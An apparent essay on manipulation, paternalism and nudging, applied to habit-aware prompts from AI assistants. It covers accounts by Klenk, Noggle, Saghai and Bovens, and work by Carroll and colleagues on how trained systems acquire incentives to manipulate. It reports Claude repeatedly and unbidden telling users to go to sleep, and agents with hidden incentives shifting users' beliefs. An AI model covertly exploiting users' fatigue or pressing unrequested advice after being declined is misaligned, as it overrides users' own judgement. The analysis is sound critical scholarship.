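Guilt trips and nagging suggest another explanation: the manipulator makes it harder to refuse. An early version comes from a book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In their example, a doctor lets a patient know she will be upset if he doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced he needs it, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. She hasn't given him a reason to think the drug will help. Her authority makes it awkward and difficult to refuse, but this isn't coercion, which would make refusing overwhelmingly hard.

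The pressure view helps define manipulation, which can otherwise become a catch-all category. According to *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012), the predominant scheme in bioethics divides influence into rational persuasion, coercion by irresistible threats, and manipulation, which means everything in between. The tablets prompt contains neither an argument nor a threat, so on that scheme it would be manipulation. On the pressure view it isn't, because ignoring the message leaves the runner no worse off than if she had never received it.

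She does lose something by ignoring the streak prompt, but the company created that loss. Before it began counting, she could skip a day without losing anything. It then displayed a running total, made it reset to zero after a missed day, and sent the message on the last evening, when she was about to lose her streak. "I've missed you" adds a social penalty by making her absence seem like letting someone down. The streak prompt has to imitate the kind of real relationship that the patient in the example wanted to protect with his doctor.

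But the pressure is slight, and the theory sets no clear minimum for how much pressure counts as manipulation. A shop that ends a discount tonight also presses customers to buy now, and few people would call every deadline manipulative. The discount does differ from the streak, because it is worth money to the customer, while the streak has only the importance that the company's display gives it. But that difference concerns whether the loss deserves the user's attention, which is closer to the false emphasis view, and has little to do with how hard she finds it to refuse.

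Noggle's original 1996 account can explain much of what is wrong with the streak prompt. The message emphasizes a number that has no bearing on whether she needs the assistant that evening. Designers who think the number is meaningless are trying to make her overrate it. But if they sincerely believe that daily use is good for her, they aren't manipulating her on this account, even though the pressure on her is the same.

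In 2025 Noggle tried to unite pressure and trickery in his Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. On this account, manipulation induces a mistake, either by tricking someone into a faulty belief or emotion or by pressuring her to act against her own better judgement. The runner makes the second kind of mistake if she thinks she should be asleep and opens the app anyway. If a 40-day streak earned her a free month's subscription, opening the app for ten seconds would be sensible, so the prompt would not be manipulative on this account.

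Some victims of pressure don't seem to make any mistake. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food. Klenk uses the case against Noggle's earlier account, because the husband doesn't need to give his wife a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. The case also challenges the Mistake Account, because if she believes the threat, eating the food may be the best thing she can do.

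Marcia Baron, who has also written about manipulative pressure, treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. A manipulative person tries too hard to influence others, or does so in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home. An assistant that knew about the nine o'clock meeting and never mentioned the time might have this fault to a small degree. But excess can't be the whole explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who keeps offering sound arguments after someone has asked him to stop is overbearing without being manipulative. The same would be true of an assistant that sent her an accurate forecast six times in an afternoon.

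### Deception or playing on a weakness

If some manipulation is trickery and some is pressure, a definition can include both. Joel Rudinow proposed one of the first such definitions in 1978. He began with the idea that manipulators deceive, apply pressure or play on a supposed weakness. He then concluded that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition has two parts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

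The second part fits habit-aware prompts closely, because an assistant's records can show when a person tends to give in. The curry prompt qualifies because the assistant times it for evenings when the runner is tired. The streak prompt qualifies too, since most people dislike losing something they have built up, and it also meets the first part if she takes "I've missed you" literally. But "unable to resist" is too strong for either message. On the figures used earlier, she turns down the curry two times in ten.

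Playing on a weakness must also mean more than responding to one. People ask for reminders because they forget things, so every useful reminder responds to a weakness. The tablets prompt makes up for her forgetfulness by helping her do what she has already decided to do. The curry prompt relies on her tiredness to get an order she might not place if she were rested. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what she would choose without the weakness.

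Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, sees a practical problem with defining manipulation by separate criteria joined with "or". A remedy for one kind of manipulation may do nothing about another, so a developer's promise to avoid manipulation is unclear unless it specifies which kind. For example, a notice under the streak prompt could explain that the company counts the days to encourage people to return. That would address the deception, but the count would still pressure users by resetting at midnight.

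Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. He treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and have them to different degrees. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people should identify the particular feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. A developer could work from a list of such features, but it would help less with a new kind of influence that nobody had thought to include.

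### Influence chosen only because it works

Klenk thinks that trickery and pressure do involve a common kind of disregard. Under Klenk's 2021 definition, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this carelessness but later preferred "indifference", because manipulators often plan their influence with great care.

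In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that revealing reasons includes anything that helps a person act on reasons because she recognizes them, so a picture or a display of emotion can qualify as well as an argument. The tablets prompt qualifies because it reminds the user of her own decision. The influencer doesn't need to be selfless. Someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine isn't manipulating passers-by, even if he has no interest in their wider aims. A commission alone therefore doesn't make the curry prompt manipulative; the problem is that the provider picked the hour for its effect on the user's resistance.

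One way to detect indifference is to ask what the sender would do if a different message worked better. Suppose two companies both send "You usually run on Tuesdays. It's dry until six." Each then discovers that "Don't let yourself down again" gets more people to run. The first company keeps the forecast because it wants users to see why this is a good afternoon for a run. The second switches to the new message. On Klenk's account, the second company was already acting manipulatively when it sent the forecast. The companies did already differ in a way that users would feel once the more effective wording was found, though the verdict seems harsh when the forecast was true and useful.

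Something similar could work for software. Klenk suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user in that situation. A gap between the two would be a sign of indifference. In his example, a digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A version meant to reveal reasons might mention how much salt the meal contained. Someone still has to decide what the better message would have been, and Klenk admits that he hasn't fully worked out what revealing reasons involves.

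The indifference account suits AI systems because it doesn't require intentions. Website owners can run automatic tests that show different designs to different visitors, then adopt whichever sells most. That design may contain a familiar trick, such as an exhausting cancellation process, even though nobody intended to trick anyone. This is hard to classify as manipulation if manipulation requires an intention to mislead. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, asks instead whether the purpose of revealing reasons explains the choice of means, and that purpose can be a function of the software. The streak counter's function, for instance, is to bring people back, which we can establish from how the company built and tested it, without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

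A harder case involves a well-meaning designer who works on reminders for people with high blood pressure. The assistant sends them this message: "Miss tonight's tablet and you could have a stroke." Assume that one missed tablet adds very little to the risk. Whether the message is manipulative depends on what the designer was thinking and on which account of manipulation one accepts.

| The designer's thinking | Influencer's own standard | Objective standard | Indifference |
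|---|---|---|---|
| He knows the message exaggerates, but he wants people to stay well | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| He wrongly believes the danger is that great, and he wants people to understand it | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| He has no view about the danger, and keeps whichever wording gets the most tablets taken | Probably not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

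The third designer is most like an automated system, and Klenk's account handles his case better than the influencer's own standard does, because it captures the complaint that he frightened people without caring whether they had anything to fear. The second designer is a problem for Klenk, as he is for Noggle, because his patients are just as misled as the others. One can call him wrong, and perhaps negligent about the medical facts, without saying that he manipulated anyone. *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds to the difficulty by wording the definition differently. Read literally, that definition makes any influence manipulative if the method fails to reveal reasons, including an honest but muddled explanation.

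On Klenk's account, the first designer is manipulative despite having good motives. Klenk explicitly counts parents and paternalistic designers as manipulators when they care whether someone has good reasons to act but not whether their method shows her those reasons. For him, "manipulative" is a description that doesn't imply wrongdoing, and parents of small children are often justified in manipulating them. The designer could accept the label and argue that preventing strokes matters more. Most people use the word to mean a wrong done to a person's judgement, and they would need to add an argument to Klenk's definition to show that such a wrong has occurred.

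Harmless influence shows why that further argument is needed. An assistant might add a joke to the run prompt to cheer the runner up after a bad meeting. It is trying to change how she feels, and it doesn't choose the joke to show her reasons for being cheerful, so both conditions hold. Klenk accepts that lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other in this sense, often legitimately. He suggests that manipulation is wrong in contexts whose norms call for persuasion. Those contexts plausibly include messages about medicine or spending from an assistant that someone relies on for advice, but not a joke. But a developer who forbade all influence that ignores reasons would have to forbid the joke too.

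Klenk himself raises a larger worry. A system that only predicts text doesn't choose its words to reveal reasons, so all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative, and the term would no longer separate good uses from bad ones. The natural solution is to assess the product that sends the message. Prompts from the same language model would serve different functions if one company selected them by whether they bear on the user's plans and another by how often people tap them.

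### Does manipulation need an intention?

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) study how a system can manipulate people without its designers intending it. They divide the concept of manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and consider how to measure each.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. The researchers recommend drawing a causal diagram, with arrows leading from the system's actions to its reward. The system has an incentive to control anything on such a path. For the curry prompt, one path runs from the message to tonight's order and then to the reward. If training rewards a whole month of orders, another path runs through the user's habits, because a person who gets used to ordering takeaway will order again next week. Measuring success over a longer period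 can therefore create an incentive to change the user herself.

Systems don't always learn to do what they have an incentive to do, so Carroll and colleagues consider intent as well as incentives. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness and insist that designers remain responsible. Hal Ashton's definition, which they discuss, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish when nobody can read the system's model of the world.

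Another approach is to test the assistant's behaviour. The researchers cite Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who roughly define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For the curry prompt, testers could simulate users who accept dinner suggestions equally often at every hour and let the assistant learn from them. If the messages stopped clustering on exhausting days, that would be evidence that the assistant had been tracking the link between tiredness and acceptance. It would not show how much planning lay behind the timing, and researchers had no agreed threshold for that in 2023.

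Defining manipulation without intent also has a problem. A system that tries messages at random might once send something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too lax, since the system doesn't do it consistently.

They are less convincing about covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. They think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. The runner who sees through the streak prompt fits neither description. She dislikes the tactic, so she hasn't been persuaded, but a threat to reset her streak isn't coercion either.

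One definition the researchers cite counts an action as harmful if the person would on balance have been better off without it. Applying it to the curry prompt requires deciding whether "without it" means silence, a plainer suggestion or a different assistant, and whether she would have ordered anyway. The researchers conclude that any such choice of comparison involves value judgements. They also doubt that all influence should count as manipulation, because software that chooses maths exercises can't be useful without influencing what students believe.

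Later work uses these distinctions but does not settle them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies them to European law and relies on intent to distinguish systematic manipulation from chance. It treats covertness as a useful proxy that can sometimes backfire. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that works by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason, and the word "deliberately" still implies intention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her.

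*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses changes in belief as a measurable sign of manipulation. It builds on a study by Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives could shift users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. An experimenter who gives an agent its hidden incentive knows what the agent is pursuing, but an outsider looking at a commercial assistant has to guess. Measuring belief change would also miss some of the disputed cases, since the streak prompt can bring the runner back without changing her beliefs.

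Philosophers had already been loosening the requirement of intent for human manipulators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Baron argues that it is enough for the manipulator to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how to get her to do it.

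The same survey gives several possible answers for software. One could drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and deny that software manipulates anyone. One could also say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or adopt Klenk's view that it manipulates when it operates without concern for how its influence works. The last possibility traces the manipulation to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

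That last answer is the easiest to apply to a company, because it requires evidence about people. When the curry prompt starts arriving on exhausting evenings, the staff may not know why. But if they leave the timing rule in place after someone has seen the pattern in the records, they are choosing to keep it.

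## The dispute over steering people for their own good

Whoever wrote the rule behind the bedtime prompt ("It's 1 a.m. and you have a nine o'clock meeting. Perhaps stop here") presumably just wanted the runner to get some sleep, since the prompt doesn't earn a commission or protect a streak. But she never asked for advice about sleep, and many people would resent a colleague who talked to them like this every night. They would be objecting to paternalism, which philosophers have argued about since at least the nineteenth century. The dispute took a new turn in 2003, when Thaler and Sunstein proposed that institutions steer people towards better choices without forcing them.

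### Soft paternalism and libertarian paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* requires a paternalistic act to interfere with someone without her consent, and to be done only because the person interfering believes it will make her better off or promote her interests.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg defended what he called soft paternalism, the view that one may interfere with a person's choice for her own good only if the choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or to find out whether it is. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to, whereas a hard paternalist might stop him even then.

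Feinberg's list of things that make a choice less voluntary includes ignorance, coercion, fatigue and time pressure. Someone preparing slides at 1 a.m. may be both tired and rushed, so Feinberg's view would support making sure the runner has noticed the time. It would also require the assistant to stop once she replies that she knows how late it is and wants to finish, unless she is so exhausted that her reply isn't voluntary either.

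Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism restricts the method instead. It aims to steer people towards what they themselves judge better while leaving them free to decline. The people don't have to be tired or confused. An employer may automatically enrol alert, well-informed staff in a pension scheme, provided they can easily leave. But it excludes the force that a soft paternalist would use at the bridge. The two views can disagree in both directions:

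| What the assistant does at 1 a.m. | Feinberg's soft paternalism | Libertarian paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the time and the meeting once | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Locks the laptop until she confirms that she knows the time | Acceptable if there is real doubt that she knows | Hard to justify, because it blocks her |
| Keeps suggesting bed after she has said she is choosing to stay up | Hard to justify | Acceptable if she would judge herself better off and can easily ignore it |

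Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and a text message is barely interference by comparison, so the middle column extends his view. Many writers, including Lichtenberg (2016), treat "soft" and "libertarian" paternalists as one group.

Paternalists also disagree about whether they may correct only a person's means or her ends as well. Suppose a man is about to jump out of a window because he expects to float to the ground. A weak paternalist would restrain him because he is wrong about a fact. If he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist, who is willing to overrule people's values, would restrain him. Libertarian paternalists say they address only means. The bedtime prompt also addresses only means if the runner mainly wants to be alert at nine. But if she would rather give an excellent presentation on four hours' sleep, an assistant that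 keeps urging her to stop has chosen an end for her, even though the wording of the prompt is the same.

### Better off by whose judgement?

Defenders of steering start from the idea that people should judge for themselves what makes them better off. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, quotes the editor of the blog that accompanied Thaler and Sunstein's book, who wrote that the aim is to make people better off "as defined or judged by themselves". Sunstein's favourite comparison is a satellite navigation device. It suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen, and she can take another road, so it is hard to see how the suggestion insults her.

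The tablets prompt works in the same way, because she set its aim, but the assistant guessed the aim of the bedtime prompt. A defender might justify the guess by appealing to what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Saghai makes a similar appeal in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), a reply to his critics. He thinks libertarian paternalism can justify a nudge only if the person endorses its aim, or would endorse it if fully rational.

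Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to this appeal in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and expect the agent's true preferences to appear once the errors caused by the shell are removed. The three economists find no psychological basis for this picture. They imagine a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still want whatever he saw first without making any error in reasoning, so there may be no hidden preference for the planner to discover.

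The runner is in a similar position if she says at six in the evening that she will be in bed by midnight, but at one in the morning wants to keep working on her slides. An assistant that sides with her earlier self needs a reason. She was rested at six, but she may not have known then how bad the slides were.

Sunstein answered in 2018 that many nudges don't depend on an inner rational agent. Some people have a clear preference beforehand, and the nudge helps them act on it. Others say they have trouble with self-control. He conceded that when a nudge shapes what people later prefer, their own judgement may not identify a single best option. His defence applies to the run prompt, because she said in June that she wanted to run more, but not to the bedtime prompt, because she hasn't yet said anything about sleep.

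In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) is least worried when a nudge brings someone's action into line with her overall preferences, for instance by overcoming ignorance, inertia or weakness of will. He is more worried about a type of case he calls Exception, in which most people like her regret a certain choice but she is confident that she won't, and she may be right. If the runner knows she should stop but can't, the bedtime prompt helps with weakness of will. If she works best at night, she is an exception, and a model trained on other people's regrets will tend to misjudge her.

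### What the planner would have to know

Even if true preferences exist, a planner has to find them. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) that the planner must know what a person really prefers, how strongly each bias affects her, what she already does to counteract it, and how her biases interact. Correcting one bias alone can leave her worse off if another was offsetting it.

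If the runner always starts her slides too late and makes up for it by working at night, a prompt that gets her to bed won't fix the late starts, and she will arrive at the meeting rested but unprepared. Or she may have already set an alarm for half past one as her own limit, in which case the assistant's message corrects a problem she had under control.

A defender of such steering can reply that an assistant is much better informed than a government. It deals with one person, can read her calendar, and may remember how her last late night turned out. This weakens the objection, which Rizzo and Whitman aimed at policies for whole populations. But her calendar doesn't show why she is awake. Because the assistant can ask her, a bad guess is harder to excuse.

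In the spring of 2026, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that it kept telling them to go to sleep. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found reports from hundreds of people on Reddit, going back months. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Some people called the messages thoughtful, but others found them annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user said it tended to tell them to rest at about 8:30 in the morning.

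These messages appeared in conversations that users had started, so they weren't fully proactive prompts, but nobody had asked for the advice. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) also reports that Anthropic did not build it in as a feature. Outside experts told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude might be repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or winding up conversations that were close to the limit of how much text it can handle at once, but none could confirm a cause.

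If nobody at Anthropic decided that users should sleep more, the messages don't clearly meet the Encyclopedia's definition of paternalism, which requires a belief that the interference will do the person good. But that doesn't help a user who gets one at breakfast, and a system that doesn't know the time can't know whether someone should be in bed. On Feinberg's view, doubt about whether the user had noticed the hour might justify the first message, but by the third there is no such doubt.

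Anthropic would go too far if it fixed the model's habit of bringing up sleep by training it never to mention the subject. Users do sometimes lose track of time, and California already requires companion chatbots to remind children to take breaks.

### Control over another person's choice

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a different objection in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which applies even to a planner who knows everything. They accept that nudges leave people's options open, but they are concerned about what Saghai quotes them as calling "the control an individual has over his or her evaluations and choices". If a manager arranges the food so that a customer takes the fruit, her choice partly reflects his tactics, and she has less control over it even if he means well.

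Saghai agrees that leaving options open isn't enough and adds that a nudge must be easy to resist. In his first article, this means the person can notice the pressure, can stop herself from acting on it, and isn't in circumstances that make either much harder. He calls an influence that leaves her options open but fails this condition a "prod". One example is a television advertisement for a medicine that lists the side effects in a monotone voice while showing butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but only with effort.

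His list of circumstances that weaken resistance includes time pressure, stress, perceived authority, anxiety and fatigue. The curry prompt looks like a prod because the assistant waits until the runner is tired, but the bedtime prompt also reaches her when she is tired. The difference has to lie in how tiredness affects her ability to refuse, which can't be measured by response rates alone. She accepts the curry eight times in ten, perhaps because she likes curry, whereas Saghai asks whether she could easily refuse it if she didn't want it. A better test would count only evenings when she had told the assistant that morning that she meant to cook. If she still orders on most of them, the prompt is hard to resist. For the bedtime prompt, the test would count only evenings when she had already decided to work late.

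Saghai assesses policies by how easily an average person could resist them, which makes sense for a poster or a cafeteria that serves many people. But an assistant writes to one person and may have records of when she gives in. After six meetings, she could find it hard to refuse a message that most people would easily ignore. A company that uses those records to decide when to message her can hardly defend itself by pointing to the average user.

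Some influences work on people who have no view yet. Saghai first said that the idea of easy resistance doesn't apply to these influences, because a person with no preference has no basis for resisting. After Welch criticized this, Saghai accepted that such influences may or may not be easy to resist. A student who has never thought much about sleep might take her opinions on it from an assistant's nightly messages. If she later said she was glad of the messages, they would have partly produced her approval.

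None of this fully answers Hausman and Welch, because an influence that people could easily resist still steers those who don't. Saghai doesn't claim that such influence is always permissible. He thinks the degree of control matters most for choices that shape the broad course of a life, such as decisions about reproduction or dying, and very little for many everyday ones. By that standard, an assistant needs little justification to nudge her about one night's sleep, but much more to urge her to leave the job that keeps her up so late.

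### What has to be open to view

Sunstein's cinema example showed that announcing subliminal messages in advance doesn't make them acceptable. Bovens explains why by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. An announcement makes the general method public, which he calls type interference transparency. But subliminal images still lack token interference transparency, which requires that a person can recognize each instance when it occurs. A watchful customer can see that the fruit is at eye level and work out why, but she can't see an image that flashes past too quickly.

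Bovens requires only that a watchful person could identify each nudge if she tried. He doesn't ask for disclosure, such as a sign beside the fruit, because he thinks nudges work best when people are unaware of them. Hausman and Welch want governments to actually tell people about efforts to exploit their weaknesses, even if this makes the efforts less effective.

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate three facts about a nudge that could be open or hidden. In the cafeteria example, these are that the healthy food is at eye level, that its position affects what people choose, and that someone put it there for that reason. The runner can easily work out all three for the bedtime prompt. With the curry prompt, she sees the message but not the timing rule behind it. A sentence in the settings such as "we personalize the timing of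 suggestions" would disclose the general method but not why the prompt appeared that evening.

Personalization also makes Bovens's watchful person less effective. Every customer in a cafeteria walks past the same shelves, so any of them can complain on behalf of the rest, but someone who gets a private message can't see what other people received, or what she would have received on an easier day. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* proposes that a nudge is transparent if the people affected can infer from it who is steering them, with what intention and by what means. For a habit-aware prompt, the means include the timing rule, so the assistant would have to state the rule in the message or make it available from there.

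De Marco and Douglas argue that people can resist a nudge they can't detect. A customer who hates salad will walk past one placed at eye level without suspecting that anyone is trying to influence her. If De Marco and Douglas are right, the case for transparency can't rest on the idea that people can only resist what they notice. It needs another basis, such as holding the sender to account. A developer would then need to check separately whether a prompt is open and whether it is easy to refuse.

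### "Some framing is unavoidable"

Defenders of nudges often answer all these objections by saying that nobody can avoid influencing people. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, make a similar point about software, where every colour, icon and ordering of messages may favour some choice. If influence is inevitable, choosing the kind that does people good may seem harmless.

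The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of manipulation answers with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

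The story shows that an action needs its own justification once someone chooses it for its effect. The surgeon's aim, unlike Jones's, isn't malicious, and a good aim may supply that justification. But she still has to defend both her aim and her method, and can't just say that she had to choose some wording. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* similarly argues that governments take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives.

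The defence is weaker still for an assistant because, unlike the cafeteria, it has the option of doing nothing. It doesn't have to send the runner anything at 1 a.m. If it does write, it has to choose some words, but the company doesn't have to test twenty versions and keep the one that most often gets people to bed. But silence isn't always neutral. If she has come to rely on the reminder to take her tablets, an evening without it will affect her as much as any message could.

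### Whether nudges can give reasons

Another complaint is that nudges take advantage of poor reasoning. Automatic pension enrolment works largely because people tend to leave things as they are. The Encyclopedia's article on paternalism notes that automatic enrolment may reinforce this habit by rewarding it.

In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy disputes this description, arguing that many nudges give people reasons. An employer that makes a pension plan the default is implicitly recommending it, and a surgeon who chooses to say that 90% of patients survive conveys that she thinks well of the operation. Employees and patients who follow these cues are taking advice. They do so quickly and without much thought, but trusting someone who knows more is often sensible.

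Levy's argument fits some nudges better than others. In an experiment that the Encyclopedia describes, researchers hung a painting of eyes above an office coffee pot, and people paid for their coffee more often. Most of the workers questioned either hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. Painted eyes aren't evidence that anyone is watching, so they give people a poor reason to pay, if any.

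Where Levy is right, the sender takes on an adviser's duties. An implied recommendation is worth following only if somebody competent has made it honestly. "Your usual is one tap away" suggests that the assistant thinks the curry would suit her tonight, but the message may be there because of the commission. The bedtime prompt is better because it gives its reason, so she can judge whether the meeting matters. A message telling someone to rest at 8:30 in the morning looks like advice but has no judgement behind it.

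### Reminders as part of a person's own will

Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson defend reminders without treating the person reminded as defective. Psychologists have shown that people make many mistakes in experiments, yet most manage their lives fairly well. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson (2009) suggest that human rationality depends on scaffolding. People "offload" much of their practical reasoning onto their surroundings, so they perform badly when an experimenter puts them somewhere unfamiliar. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting the Akrasia in ADHD* gives the example of someone who sets out her running clothes before going to bed, while her will is strong, to help herself when it is weak.

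On this view, the runner's reminder about her tablets is one of the ways she carries out her own decisions. Taking it away to protect her autonomy would make it harder for her to do what she has decided. The same reasoning could apply to sleep. According to Utrecht University's *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, Anderson later directed a four-year, €500,000 project on bedtime procrastination and supports for the will, partly funded by Philips Research.

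Bovens sees little to object to when someone nudges herself or chooses a partner to do it. The bedtime prompt would qualify if the user had said on Sunday, "If I have an early meeting, tell me to stop at one." She would then have settled several of the earlier disputes herself, including what she is aiming for and whether she wants help. Asking to be told the time, however, wouldn't give the assistant permission to make her feel guilty. If she changed her mind when the time came, she could ignore a message. But if she had asked the assistant to lock her laptop, it would have to choose between Sunday's instruction and her new one.

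Mark D. White, writing from a Kantian position in the same collection as Heath and Anderson, objects that people should strengthen their wills instead of letting them waste away by relying on external controls. Bovens has a related worry about what he calls infantilization, where people who are constantly nudged may take less responsibility for their own welfare. He compares it to a teacher who shouts to get attention and has to shout louder every month. He stresses that this is an empirical question and hard to test, because a nudge that works in the short run can still fail in the long run. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* reports research suggesting that employees steered by digital nudges may lose some of their ability to think through ethical decisions, and predicts that AI assistants will be a stronger influence.

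Heath and Anderson's picture suggests a partial reply. Everyone relies on external aids, and someone who no longer has to remember to take her tablets can use her attention for something else. The loss of a skill matters only if she wanted to keep it. Few people want to practise remembering their tablets, but many would like to be able to stop working without being told.

### Steering that keeps adjusting

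Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, argues in *'Hypernudge'* (2017) that data-driven systems have changed the nature of nudging. Unlike the fruit in a cafeteria, which stays where the manager put it, a hypernudge is personal, and the system keeps revising it in response to what the person does and what it learns from others. Nallur and colleagues explain how this could work on a phone. The software infers a user's likely biases from her habits, tries various nudges at different times of day, and uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to keep those that work on her. Because the system adjusts the nudges by itself, they say, she loses the power to withdraw her consent.

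The bedtime prompt could develop along these lines. The runner ignores the version about the nine o'clock meeting. The next week's version mentions how badly she slept on Monday, and a later one mentions the colleague who is depending on her. She might find each message easy to resist and still give in eventually. If each has a 10% chance of success and one arrives every night for two weeks, the chance that at least one of them works is

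1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.77

That assumes the assistant learns nothing from her refusals. If it does learn, the chance is higher. Saghai's condition therefore has to apply to the whole series of messages as well as to each one.

Defenders can point out that a personalized system could learn that the runner is one of Bovens's exceptions and leave her alone, which a uniform policy can't do. Adaptation gives her more control if the system stops when she refuses, but takes control away if it responds to a refusal by trying a different approach.

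Nallur and colleagues propose that designers show that a nudge measurably benefits the user, let her refuse it without penalty, treat people fairly and make the nudging visible to her. They ask whether frequent messages from an electronic wallet that recommends investments could amount to harassment. They also ask how a user who consented once, perhaps through a default setting, would know that she could withdraw her consent. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* discusses the fear that governments' nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control, individually or democratically. Users of a commercial assistant have even fewer means of control, since they can't vote out the company that runs it.

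### Boosts as the alternative

In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff set out another approach, the boost, which improves a person's competence to make her own choices. One of the best-known examples is teaching doctors and patients to restate a probability as a count, such as 10 people in every 1,000, which makes medical test results much easier to understand. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it can hardly work without her knowledge. Its effect should also last after it ends. If the manager moves the fruit away from eye level, customers will probably go back to the cake, but a patient who has learned to convert percentages can do it again at the next hospital.

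Strengthening people's capacity to choose well appeals to those who dislike being steered at all. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein uses the term antipaternalists for people who think the findings about human error justify, at most, efforts of this kind.

To boost the runner, the assistant might show her on a Sunday afternoon that her last five presentations each took two hours longer than she had planned. It could then help her make a rule, such as "If it's eleven and I have an early meeting, I'll write down the next step and close the laptop." After a month, it could stop mentioning the subject and see what she does. The boost has worked if she now stops when she means to, and equally if she sometimes stays up because she has decided the slides are worth it.

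Boosts also have drawbacks. They take time and effort, which exhausted people don't have, and someone who has lost track of the hour at 1 a.m. needs to be told the time rather than taught to plan better. Many skills aren't worth learning when a reminder is enough. Whoever provides a boost also chooses what it teaches, so a company could offer plenty of help with productivity and none with saying no to work. Defenders of nudging don't have to reject boosts, however. Sunstein counts warnings and plain information as nudges, and some of those leave people better informed the next time.

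Nudging and boosting differ most over whether the person should eventually stop needing prompts. A nudge can keep working for years without the person learning anything, whereas a successful boost makes later prompts unnecessary. If a boost worked, a company that judged its assistant by response rate would see only that the runner had stopped responding.

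## Does a prompt still work when the user knows why it was sent?

If the curry prompt is manipulative because it hides that the assistant picks evenings when the runner seldom refuses, it should lose much of its effect once she knows this. The run prompt hides little, so it should work about as well after she learns why it was sent. One reason to accept Bovens's view that nudges work best unnoticed is that people who learn that someone is steering them may resist simply to assert their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

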